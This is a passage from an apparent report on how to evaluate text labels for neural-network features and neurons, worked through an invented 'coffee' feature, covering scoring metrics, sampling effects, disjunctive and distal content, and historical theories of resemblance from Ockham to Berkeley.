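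*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) also uses the swapped terms. It illustrates the problem of breadth with a neuron that fires on pets. The neuron fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. In the terms used here, "animal" has perfect precision and "dog" has perfect recall, but only "pet" has both, so it scores highest on intersection over union.

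They used this example to develop two tests for the scores themselves. The first takes a correct label and removes it at random from half the inputs it applies to, which makes it too narrow. The second adds the label to inputs it doesn't apply to, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Suppose "coffee" is the correct label for F. If we remove it from half the coffee passages, recall stays at about 0.90, while F1 drops from 0.72 to 0.45. If we add it to 200 random passages from the other topics, precision stays at about 0.61, while F1 drops to 0.52. Of the 18 scores they tested, only five passed both tests: F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. They present the tests as a minimum standard, so passing them doesn't guarantee that a score is reliable.

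Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), applied a similarly strict standard to GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They took each explanation to mean that the neuron fires on all and only the texts that refer to a certain concept, so a correct explanation would have a precision and recall of 1. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates. This shows that an explanation can have a good simulation score and still often be wrong about when the neuron fires, though perhaps nobody should expect a neuron to meet the standard exactly.

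### How sampling can change the winner

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, was one of the scores that failed Oikarinen, Yan and Weng's tests. In detection scoring, AUROC is the probability that the simulator rates a random active passage above a random inactive one, counting ties as half. For yes-or-no predictions, it equals the average of the label's accuracy on active passages and its accuracy on inactive passages.

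This score reverses the ranking for F. "Coffee" correctly classifies 60% of the active passages and 99.8% of the inactive ones, for a score of 0.80. "Hot drinks" correctly classifies 90% and 97.6%, for a score of 0.94. The broader label scores higher because its 230 false predictions are spread among 9,700 inactive passages. A random sample of 50 of those passages would include, on average, only about one hot-drinks passage that the label gets wrong.

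Using harder inactive passages reverses the result again. Suppose we draw them only from the 230 hot-drinks passages on which F is silent.

| Inactive passages used in the test | "Coffee" | "Hot drinks" |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| About hot drinks | 0.76 | 0.45 |

"Hot drinks" is now wrong about every inactive passage, while "coffee" is wrong about only 20. Passages on which a similar latent fires are therefore useful, and the harder version of the test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes them. But because these passages are chosen to be difficult, the error rate on them is a poor guide to how often the label will be wrong in ordinary use.

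Small samples make it even harder to detect a label that is too broad. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) shows the explaining model the ten sentences that activate a latent most strongly, then tests the description with ten random sentences on which the latent is inactive. For F, ten random inactive passages have a 79% chance of including none about hot drinks, in which case the test cannot penalise the broader label. The study attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the procedure. These choices also affect which latents are studied. Getting about 250 active latents required sampling 300 from an autoencoder for Pythia-160M but 2,000 from one for a larger language model, Apertus-8B, with a different activation threshold for each.

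A label's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the passages. It makes sense to compare scores for two labels of the same latent on the same passages, but usually not to compare a 0.9 from one paper with a 0.8 from another.

### Illusions from the strongest firings

The 20 strongest firings of F are all on coffee passages, so the label "coffee" has a precision of 1 on those firings. "Hot drinks" and "text of any kind" also have a precision of 1 there, because they cover every coffee passage, so we can't use the strongest firings alone to decide how broad the label should be. Only 160 of F's other 280 firings are on coffee passages, so the precision of "coffee" on those is 0.57.

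For a long time, the standard way to check a label was to show people the inputs that activated a unit most strongly and ask whether the label fitted them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng show that this measures only what this report calls precision, and only for the strongest activations. Bills and colleagues tested explanations on a mixture of strongly activating and random excerpts. The random excerpts add inactive cases but few weak activations, because of 20 random passages in F's sample, fewer than one on average would activate F at all.

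A unit's strongest firings can also suggest a single, simple meaning when the actual meaning is more complicated. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Bolukbasi and colleagues, describes this in BERT, an earlier language model. The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can suggest a clear theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. The same happens with directions that combine several neurons, so switching from neurons to directions isn't enough to avoid the problem. The researchers attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of the sentences people could write.

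We can reproduce the effect of the dataset with F. Suppose we replace the original sample with 10,000 passages from a funeral trade magazine, of which 20 are about coffee, 30 about other hot drinks, 1,000 about coffins and 8,950 about other things. If F fires on each topic at the same rate as before, we would expect about 18 firings on coffee, 9 on other hot drinks, 500 on coffins and 19 on the rest.

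| Label | Precision, original sample | Precision, funeral sample | Recall, both samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Coffin | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The feature hasn't changed, but a researcher with the second sample would probably label it "coffin". Precision depends on how common each topic is in the dataset, whereas recall depends only on how F responds within a topic. So a label with good precision on web pages may have poor precision on legal documents.

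Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing a label on several datasets. Bricken and colleagues ask for a description that makes sense on a diverse dataset, including artificial examples written to test it. Testing F on both samples would show that neither simple label is good enough, but not which sample, if either, has the right proportions for deciding what F represents. The model's training data might be a natural choice, but using it requires an argument for why training should matter to content.

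### Weak firings

Having people check a label over the whole range of activations is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* estimates that it would cost about $600 to have three people rate every picture in the dataset for a single neuron and label. Raters in the paper's trial were also wrong about 13% of the time. When a concept is rare, false positives can then outnumber correct identifications. If one person with that error rate checked F's sample for coffee, they would correctly identify about 174 coffee passages and wrongly mark about 1,274 others as coffee.

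To reduce the cost, they mostly show raters the pictures that affect the correlation most, where the neuron is very active and a cheap image model predicts that the concept is present. They then correct for the uneven sampling and combine several ratings of each picture using Bayes' rule. This reduced the cost of their full study from an estimated $108,000 to $720, with some loss of accuracy. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a later version of the study, reports an expected error of about 20% to 25% in the estimated correlation with three raters and 180 pictures per neuron.

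Yes-or-no scores also ignore how strongly a feature fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested the effect of this on 80 artificial features whose correct descriptions were known. Each feature responded strongly to one scene, moderately to another and not at all to a third. The paper compared the correct description with one that swapped the strong and moderate scenes. Both descriptions predict that the feature fires on the same two scenes, so a yes-or-no score can't reliably tell them apart. With ties counted as half, a score that tracked strength ranked the correct description higher 42 percentage points more often than yes-or-no detection did. The gap would presumably be smaller for real features, because the two descriptions in this test differed only in strength.

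But real features respond to different concepts at different strengths. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) first listed the 80 most active units in a layer of Gemma 2 2B for each part of speech. About 38% were shared across all four parts of speech, compared with about 18% for the latents of an autoencoder with 16,000 units. This measure counts a unit as mixed whether it responds to nouns and verbs identically or at very different strengths.

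They therefore developed a score that compares the full distributions. For a unit and *k* concepts, let *fᵢ* be the distribution of the unit's activations on concept *i*, and let M be the average of these distributions:

D = √( [H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k )

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If the unit responds in the same way to every concept, M is the same as each *fᵢ* and D is 0. If the distributions don't overlap at all, D is 1. The average score on a dataset with 14 categories of Wikipedia article was 0.41 for the model's own units, 0.62 for the latents of the 16,000-unit autoencoder, and 0.68 with 65,000 latents.

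A high score means that someone who knows how strongly a unit is firing can often tell which of the 14 categories is present, but the unit may not represent any of them. The score does suggest another way to interpret F's firings on tea. If F always fires strongly on coffee and weakly on tea, the weak firings might be signs of a related drink or of lower confidence, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, rather than errors. Labels that treat every firing alike rule out these possibilities.

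### Sensitivity

The opposite failure is a feature that doesn't fire on text that fits its label. Examples of the feature firing can't reveal this, but one way to check is to write new texts that fit the label and see whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this for a latent labelled "web development instructions" on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. The texts didn't activate the latent at all. The paper's own method produced a much narrower label that mentioned the programming language Dart and specific terms from Dart code, and texts written to fit this label activated the latent strongly.

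The first label was either too broad or wrong. But this kind of test measures only recall, so it favours narrow labels. The Dart label's success doesn't show that it covers everything else that makes the latent fire.

When a text fits the label but the feature doesn't fire, either the label or the feature could be at fault. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tried to separate these possibilities by not using a label. They collected 15 passages that activated a feature, the ten that activated it most strongly and five others chosen with a preference for stronger activations. They then asked a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires. When they also gave the model an automatically generated description of the feature, the new texts were less likely to activate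 it. They think this is because such descriptions are sometimes too general.

The study started with 10,000 of the roughly one million latents in an autoencoder trained on a layer of Gemma 2 2B. It excluded latents that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples, which left 2,061. Most of these had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 whose automatic descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth.

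The 82 are only about 6% of the latents with good descriptions, so poor sensitivity is uncommon in this sample. But the researchers had already excluded almost four-fifths of the latents they began with, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured simpler ones. The result still shows that a high description score doesn't guarantee high sensitivity, and the correlation between the two was only 0.24.

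Poor sensitivity could still be an artefact if the new texts weren't similar enough to the originals. To check this, annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with examples that had activated it, without knowing which texts had failed. They judged 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the latent.

Larger autoencoders had lower sensitivity on average. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 latents, depending on how many were active at once, and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of autoencoder. The trend fits with feature absorption, which they treat as a special case of poor sensitivity.

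Measuring sensitivity without a label keeps a bad description from lowering a feature's score, but it leaves open what the feature represents. The test texts depend on which similarities a language model reproduces when it writes a text "like these". Given F's examples, it would probably write about coffee, and F would probably score well because English texts about coffee tend to contain the word. A feature that scores badly may be an unreliable detector of a broad concept or a reliable detector of a narrower one.

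## Listing the concepts that fit the same responses

The invented feature F fires on 180 of 200 passages about coffee, 90 of 300 about tea and other hot drinks, 10 of 20 about coffins, and 20 of the other 9,480. Labels other than "coffee" and "hot drinks" could also fit these responses. At least five kinds of content could explain them, and which firings count as mistakes depends on which kind F represents.

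### Five readings of one record

| Reading | Possible content of F | False firings | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad concept | Hot drinks | 30 | 230 |
| A narrow concept with errors | Coffee | 120 | 20 |
| A disjunction | Coffee or coffins | 110 | 30 |
| Several separate contents | Coffee on some occasions, tea or coffins on others | At least 20 | Depends on the occasion |
| A concept without a word | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

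The broad reading treats the different inputs that make a feature fire as examples of one concept. The Anthropic researchers read their code-error feature this way when it fired on division by zero as well as on misspelt variables. This reading usually produces more misses, since a broad concept also covers many inputs on which the feature does not fire.

The narrow reading keeps a simple label and counts the firings that don't fit it as errors. This needs a justification besides simplicity, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests one. Suppose a network works almost like a simple circuit that checks whether two shapes are the same, but on a few inputs it treats different shapes as the same and gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents the shapes, because this helps explain the wrong answer. By that standard, F's firing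 on a funeral passage would be an error if it led the model to wrongly predict a mention of a barista. If it has no such effect, we need another reason to call it an error.

Some firings are neither correct detections nor errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who thinks of a dog on hearing the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" Even if no dog is around, the person has not formed a false belief. Such firings are probably common in language models, because they predict upcoming text. F might fire on a passage about tea because a comparison with coffee often comes next, without the model misclassifying tea as coffee.

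On the disjunctive reading, F represents "coffee or coffins", so it is correct when either is present but doesn't indicate which. A feature with several separate contents would instead represent different things on different occasions. The word "bank", for example, means "riverbank" or "lender" depending on context, but never the disjunction of the two. A feature could work like this if the other features active at the same time determined how later layers used it.

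Real features can be hard to classify. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined features from public autoencoders for the language model Llama 3.1 8B. One had the automatic label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It fired on exposure to loud noise and exposure to new ideas, which fits the label, but also on the exposure of a photograph. The feature might represent a very broad concept, three separate concepts, or just the word "exposure". Ronge and colleagues leave open whether it combines several human concepts or just has a bad label.

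F might also follow a category that people have never named. Any English label would then be approximate, and F's apparent errors would follow a pattern that the label hides.

### Specificity, distance and shared extensions

A single input can activate features at several levels of generality. *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists the five features that fire most strongly on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". One is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The others respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, to words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate", to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to the names of landmarks. All five fire on this word, so distinguishing them requires other inputs, such as "мосту", a form of the Russian word for bridge, or "Machu Picchu".

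Labels can suggest finer distinctions than the features make. Ronge and colleagues found five latents about coffee in one layer, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". They wrote ten words or phrases to fit each label and measured how strongly all five latents responded, after rescaling. If the labels were accurate, each list should have activated its own latent most, but only two of the five did. A latent whose label mentioned wine and coffee responded weakly even to its own list, which included "Pinot Noir" and "Cold brew".

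Contents also differ in how far they are from the system's input. Landau and Keren describe a chain from a dog, through reflected light and an image on the retina, to a state in someone's brain. The state could represent any link in that chain. For a language model, the chain runs from coffee to a writer's words about it, and then to the tokens the model receives. The drink is a distal content, far from the input, and the string "coff" is a proximal one, close to it.

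A latent in the 29th of Llama's 32 layers was labelled "references to coffee", but Ronge and colleagues found that it fires on the token "coff", so it responds to "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". Another, labelled as about Morocco, also fired on "morsel" and "morals". They conclude that these features refer to strings of characters, not to the concepts in their labels.

This complicates the disjunctive reading of F. "Coffee or coffins" is an odd combination of things in the world, but words that start with "coff" form a unified class. Moving the content closer to the input removes the disjunction, but then F no longer represents the drink. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober treat these two difficulties separately and call the challenge of solving both at once "the hard problem."

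Some features are hard to classify even as distal or proximal. The latent labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fires on tokens that follow "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself. It could represent whatever someone is drinking, which is distal, or a position in a phrase, which is proximal.

Different concepts can also apply to exactly the same things, like the Babylonians' two concepts of Venus. *Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that a model without a feature for New York City could pick out the city by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". New data can sometimes separate such pairs. If every coffee passage in a sample mentioned breakfast, a few passages about coffee after dinner would separate "coffee" from "coffee at breakfast".

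No data could separate some other pairs of concepts. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan argues that existing scientific theories of content can't single out "cow" from alternatives such as "cow stage", a brief slice of a cow's life. Wherever there is a cow there is also a cow stage, so the two have the same causes and carry the same information. Anyone using a label as a monitor can ignore this problem, because labels that apply together in every possible case also predict the same firings. Williams and colleagues ask the more practical question of what makes a state represent cats and not "cat-shaped things". Data could separate those two, because a porcelain cat is cat-shaped but isn't a cat.

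### The disjunction problem in numbers

We can use F to show why good scores don't protect us from disjunctions. Let A be the passages on which F fires, C the passages that fall under a label, and T the number that do both. The F1 score is then

F1 = 2T / (|A| + |C|)

For "coffee", this is 360/500, or 0.72. Suppose we extend the label to a further class of *n* passages, none of which it already covers, and F fires on *k* of them. The new score is

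F1′ = (2T + 2k) / (|A| + |C| + n)

Adding the tops and bottoms of two fractions always gives a value between them, so the new score lies between the old one and 2k/n. It is higher than the old score exactly when 2k/n > F1, or

k/n > F1/2

So adding a class to the label raises F1 whenever the fraction of that class's passages on which F fires is more than half the current F1. For "coffee", the threshold is 36%. F fires on 50% of the coffin passages, so adding them raises F1 to 380/520, or 0.731. It fires on only 30% of the passages about tea and other hot drinks, so adding those to "coffee" instead lowers F1 to 0.675. By this measure, "coffee or coffins" is a better label than either "coffee" or "hot drinks".

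The rule does not depend on whether the classes have anything in common. Since F1 is never above 1, the threshold is never above 50%, and adding any class on which the feature fires more than half the time will improve an imperfect label. The threshold is lower for worse labels. A label with an F1 of 0.4 improves with the addition of any class on which the feature fires more than 20% of the time, so disjunctions are easiest to justify for the features researchers understand least.

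The result also depends on how the inputs are grouped. Suppose all 90 firings on tea and other hot drinks were in a group of 150 passages set in cafés. F would fire on 60% of that group, and adding it would raise the score from 0.731 to 0.836. Removing a class also raises the score if F fires on a smaller share of it than the threshold. If the 20 coffee passages that F misses were all about espresso, "coffee other than espresso, or coffins" would score 0.76. If we keep adding and removing smaller and smaller classes, we end up with a list of the 300 passages on which F fires, which scores 1.

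A second dataset may not rule out the disjunction. In the imagined sample from a funeral trade magazine, "coffins" has an F1 of 0.647 and "coffee or coffins" has 0.662. The disjunction therefore beats both simple labels in both samples, so a researcher who wanted a label that holds up across datasets would have a reason to choose it.

The original sample contains only 20 coffin passages, too few to estimate F's firing rate on them precisely. If F fired on 30% of such passages overall, it would still fire on 10 or more in about 5% of samples this size. A larger sample could establish whether the rate is above 36%, and therefore which label scores higher, but not whether the firings on coffins are errors.

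### Rules against disjunctions

#### Penalising long descriptions

An obvious response is to prefer short descriptions. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to autoencoders, using the principle of minimum description length. They ask how many bits it would take to send a model's activations to a friend who has the autoencoder's list of directions. If L₀ latents are active out of D, and each activation takes B bits, the cost for each token is at most about

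L₀ (B + log₂ D)

The log₂ D term is the number of bits needed to identify each active latent. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits for each activation, the total is 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 of the model's own activations would take more, 5,376 bits. An autoencoder could instead have a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one would be active for any given text, but identifying it would take nearly 2,000 bits, which is also more than 1,405. (The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because it multiplies the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.)

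The same reasoning gives a rule for when to split features. Suppose A and B are each present in 10% of cases. An autoencoder could have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-way version always has fewer latents active on average, so penalising the number of active latents leads to that version. But it doesn't always have the shorter description. If A and B are independent, two latents take 0.94 bits per case to describe and three take 0.95. If A and B occur together in 9% of cases, two latents still take 0.94 bits but three take only 0.60, so adding a separate latent for the combination shortens the description.

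On images of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues found that the autoencoder that gave the shortest description of the data had features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser autoencoders had features that resembled whole digits from the dataset, and denser ones had features that resembled small fragments of digits.

This method measures the cost of sending activations, not the length of a verbal label, so it doesn't directly compare "coffee" with "coffee or coffins". But we can extend the idea to labels. Suppose a friend has the 10,000 passages, can tell which ones fall under a label, and knows how often F fires inside and outside it. The cost of telling the friend exactly where F fires is

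|C| · H(T/|C|) + (N − |C|) · H((|A| − T)/(N − |C|))

where N is the number of passages and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). Naming one concept from a list of 50,000 costs about 16 more bits.

| Label | Bits for the label | Bits for the firings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,944 | 1,944 |
| Coffee | 16 | 1,028 | 1,044 |
| Coffee or coffins | 32 | 996 | 1,028 |
| Hot drinks | 16 | 790 | 806 |
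| Hot drinks or coffins | 32 | 724 | 756 |
| A list of the 300 passages | About 1,940 | 0 | About 1,940 |

The penalty eliminates the list, which takes about as many bits as having no label. But it keeps coffins in the label, because mentioning them saves more bits than the mention adds. It also ranks "hot drinks" above "coffee", reversing their order by F1. If a passage isn't about a hot drink, F is almost certainly inactive, and knowing this saves a lot of bits across 9,500 passages.

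More data wouldn't help either. With ten times as many passages in the same proportions, adding coffins to "coffee" would save about 320 bits instead of 32, and naming coffins would still take 16. The length of a description also depends on the language. If someone's list of 50,000 concepts included "coffee or coffins" as a single entry, naming it would take no more bits than naming "coffee". To use description length as a test of content, we would first need to know which concepts should count as simple for the network.

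#### Admitting only natural kinds

Another option is to allow only natural kinds, classes such as gold or tigers whose members share an underlying nature. This would exclude "coffee or coffins" and also "dog or blow to the head", which comes up because a blow to the head might also make someone think of a dog. The philosopher Robert Rupert restricted his theory of content to natural kinds and suggested that this was necessary to block the disjunction problem. Adams and Aizawa (2017), in the same *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, doubt that he needed the restriction, given his other assumptions.

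Restricting feature labels to natural kinds excludes too much. Landmarks, code errors, base64 text and hot drinks are not natural kinds. The restriction also doesn't settle how specific a label should be, since greyhounds, dogs and mammals might all qualify.

A weaker rule would admit any class whose members are similar enough that we can learn about some of them by studying others. This is sensible for labels that people will use, but what counts as similar depends on the task. A language model predicts text, and words that start with "coff" are similar in a way that matters for predicting the next few letters. A rule based on what people find natural could exclude content that helps the network predict text.

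#### Accepting indeterminate content

We could also accept more than one answer. *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes several levels of representation, and at the lowest level a state plausibly represents all the candidates at once. But a state cannot misrepresent anything at this level. In the paper's example, a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image reaches left for an object on the right. We would like to explain the mistake by saying that the person's visual system misrepresents where the object is, but the lowest level gives no basis for that explanation. If F represented coffee, hot drinks and coffins in this sense, none of its firings on them would be errors.

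A more limited form of indeterminacy still allows some firings to be errors. Suppose F definitely represents one of three concepts, "coffee", "hot drinks" or "coffee or coffins", but it is unsettled which. The 180 firings on coffee are then correct under all three, and the 20 on other topics are errors under all three. For the remaining 100, on tea, other hot drinks and coffins, it is unsettled whether they are correct. This may well be the most accurate description of the evidence, but an engineer who has to decide whether an alarm on a coffin passage is false will still have to choose among the candidates.

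Graded content seems less promising. We could say that F represents coffee to degree 0.9, coffins to degree 0.5 and tea to degree 0.3, but these degrees just restate its firing rates. To explain the firing, they would have to come from something else, such as how the rest of the network uses F.

### Defining a concept by examples

These difficulties arise partly because researchers specify concepts through examples. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that examples alone do not fully determine a concept. He separates a concept's extension, the set of things it applies to, from its meaning, which for "cat" includes being an animal and usually having fur. People who label pictures use the meaning to sort them, but the network receives only the sorted pictures, a small part of the extension.

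Researchers who later look inside the network have a similar problem, because any finite set of examples fits many concepts. This is true whether they chose the examples themselves or collected the ones that activate a unit.

Räz still thinks there is evidence that networks learn something about meaning, namely relations between concepts, such as the connection between planes and hangars. He recommends combining methods that can go wrong for different reasons. Concept activation vectors depend on the user's examples, while feature visualisation depends on the settings used to generate a picture that activates a unit as strongly as possible. If both point to the same concept, we can be more confident in that interpretation. He also suggests artificial datasets with labels for both animals and intermediate concepts, such as body parts.

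Combining methods protects well against the quirks of any one of them, but less well against concepts that overlap closely. A constructed picture of a plane, for example, still shows a tube with wings. Agreement also means less when there are many units to choose from. Landau and Keren describe a mathematical result showing that the number of possible chance correlations grows as models get larger. Suppose a researcher has 10 examples of a concept and 10 counterexamples, and searches 34 million units that each fire at random on half of all inputs. About 32 of these units would sort the 20 inputs perfectly by chance. Real latents fire much more rarely, but a search through millions of them still needs fresh examples to confirm a match.

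Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, questions whether networks have concepts at all. Even his modest definition requires concepts to be stable, revisable representations that belong to a system. On one account he draws on, someone who has a concept of a colour must also have a concept of a contrasting colour, and at least two concepts of another kind, such as shapes, that can combine with the colour concept. Boge proposes that networks instead develop functional concept proxies. These parts of a network give it some of the abilities that a concept would give a person, but they fail under certain circumstances in ways that show they differ from concepts.

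This suggests another way to interpret F's firing on "coffin". A person with the concept of coffee might mistake tea for coffee in poor light, but similar spelling would never lead them to confuse coffee with a coffin. If F helped the model respond correctly in conversations about coffee but still fired on "coffin", it would behave like a proxy. "Coffee" might usefully describe what F does for the model most of the time without being exactly what F represents.

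Boge is more worried about the opposite case, the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", in which a network relies on something that generalises but for which nobody has a concept. In the "Clever Hans problem", by contrast, the network relies on a quirk of its data that doesn't generalise. That problem is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people. Boge discusses AlphaFold2, which predicted protein structures to within experimental accuracy in two-thirds of the cases in a 2020 competition. Scientists can't tell from good predictions of this kind which properties of the sequences the network is using.

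Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more hopeful in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise, which they call the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", and argue that interpretability research would be intractable without it. That gives researchers a reason to work as if the principle were true, but it isn't evidence that a particular feature has content we can name. Even if the principle is true, understanding a feature may require learning a new concept first.

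### Evidence that separates the readings

The most useful evidence comes from changing the form of an input while keeping its subject the same. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues described a neuron in an epilepsy patient that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry. It also fired for a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not for other pictures of Catwoman. These inputs share no shape or string of letters, so the neuron is unlikely to represent a proximal feature of the input. But the patient saw only a limited set of pictures, so the neuron may also have responded to people or things that nobody tested.

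Firing across formats doesn't always indicate a single concept. Goh and colleagues (2021) found "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. One fires for the word "spider", for pictures of spiders and for the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The neuron's content might be a broad theme, a disjunction or one thing with many associations. Räz notes that the same study found neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things.

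The features in *Scaling Monosemanticity* show a similar range. Many country features fire on descriptions of the country as well as on its name. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on photographs even though its autoencoder was not trained on any, so the network must already have represented photographs of the bridge and text about it similarly. Another feature, for security vulnerabilities in code, also fires on pictures of people bypassing security measures. These responses fit either a broad concept of insecurity or a narrower concept with loose associations.

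Ronge and colleagues found a coffee latent that behaves much more like a representation of the drink than the one that fires on "coff". It fires on coffee terms in English and in German and Japanese translations of the same passage. Shared spelling might explain the German result, since "Kaffee" looks a little like "coffee", but not the Japanese one. However, the latent doesn't fire on related words such as "portafilter" and "crema". It also fires on fragments of coffee words, so spelling may still have some influence.

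A few kinds of passage would distinguish the leading candidates for the concept F represents. The table shows which kinds F should fire on if it represents each candidate.

| New input | Coffee | Hot drinks | Coffee or coffins | The letters "coff" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian recipe for coffee | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Russian price list for coffins | No | No | Yes | No |
| An English passage about a king's coffers | No | No | No | Yes |
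| An English passage about cocoa | No | Yes | No | No |

Whichever of these readings is correct, F's responses include some errors, so one passage of each kind would prove little. A researcher would need to compare firing rates over many passages and write down the predictions before looking at the results. Otherwise, the researcher could easily dismiss a firing that contradicts a prediction as an error, or add another class to the label to cover it.

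The timing of a feature's firing can also help identify errors. Suppose a model reads "coffin" as "coff" followed by "in". A feature for coffee might reasonably fire at "coff" as a guess, because the model hasn't yet seen the rest of the word. If the feature stops firing at "in", the model has corrected the guess, which supports the narrow reading. If it stays active throughout a passage about a funeral, a disjunction or a broader concept becomes more plausible.

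Researchers can check which other features are active to help tell whether F represents the disjunction "coffee or coffins" or represents coffee in some contexts and coffins in others. F could have a different meaning in each context if other features reliably distinguish coffee from coffins and later layers combine those features with F. The disjunction fits better if the model fails to distinguish the two whenever it relies on F.

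If F follows a concept that has no word, it should respond consistently to new inputs that resemble its old ones, but every label should predict its firings badly. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test could provide evidence of that consistency, because it doesn't depend on a label. High sensitivity combined with poor scores for every proposed label wouldn't prove that F follows an unnamed concept, since the right label might be missing from the list, but it would be a good reason to study the pattern further before settling for the label with the fewest errors.

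## Deciding by resemblance

Several candidates fit F's responses, so choosing between them requires a theory of what gives a state its content. The oldest theory is that a state represents whatever it resembles. On this view, a drawing of a horse is about horses because it looks like one. Aristotle similarly described thoughts as likenesses of things.

### Likeness and generality

The fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham believed that only individuals exist, so he explained general thoughts by their likeness to individuals, not by general things they stand for. Brower-Toland (2017), in *Causation and Mental Content*, translates a passage in which Ockham argues that a simple concept is never more a likeness of one thing than of another "maximally similar to it". If a thought represents a dog by being like it, the thought represents every exactly similar dog equally well, including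 dogs that nobody has met. Likeness can't make a thought be about one identical twin rather than the other, so Ockham tied thoughts about a single individual to their causes. Dennis Stampe later used the case of identical twins to support causal theories.

Resemblance is an attractive answer to one half of the generality problem, because if F represents by resemblance, F applies to new cups of coffee without any further step.

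It does much less for the other half, which concerns breadth. Cups of coffee are not maximally similar to one another, and a cup of coffee is also somewhat like a cup of tea. *The Failure of Ockham's Nominalism*, an essay on the same theory, gives the example of a picture of Socrates, which looks like Socrates but also like human beings, two-legged animals and ugly bald men. Nothing in the picture favours one of these classes. Ockham allowed for degrees of likeness, so that Socrates is more like Plato than like an ass. But degrees only rank things. If coffee is most like F's content, tea a little less and soup less again, we still don't know where the extension ends.

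Resemblance also leaves too little room for error. If a picture represents whatever it most resembles, a bad drawing of a dog that looks more like a fox is an accurate drawing of a fox. Ockham knew a related case from Augustine, who had imagined Alexandria without ever seeing it. Augustine thought it would be a miracle if his image were accurate, but it was still an image of Alexandria.

Another standard objection is that resemblance is symmetric and representation is not. A sitter resembles her portrait as much as it resembles her, but she doesn't represent it. Two prints of one photograph are more like each other than either is like the person in it, yet neither is a picture of the other. Likewise, one firing of F is far more like another firing of F than like a cup of coffee, but it doesn't represent that other firing.

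Resemblance is also easy to find. In *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas*, Laurence and Margolis (2012) repeat Nelson Goodman's point that any two objects are similar in infinitely many ways. If we count every way equally, no pair is more alike than any other. A collection of *n* things has 2ⁿ possible classes, if any group of them counts as a class, and 2ⁿ⁻² of those, or a quarter, contain both members of any given pair. By this count, two passages about coffee have no more in common than a passage about coffee and a tax return. To make the two coffee passages more alike, we have to give some classes more weight than others, and the choice of weights then decides what resemblance was supposed to decide.

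### Locke's triangle

John Locke thought that people form general ideas by abstraction. A child notices that other people resemble her mother and her nurse, leaves out what is unique to each, and keeps what they share as the idea of a human being. In his *Essay* of 1690, Locke admitted that this takes some skill. He wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once".

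George Berkeley made fun of this passage. He took ideas to be mental images, and an image of a triangle always has particular angles and sides, so no image can be of every kind of triangle at once. He asked whether children were unable to chat about their sugar-plums until they had tacked together countless inconsistencies. In his own account, we make a particular triangle general by the way we use it.

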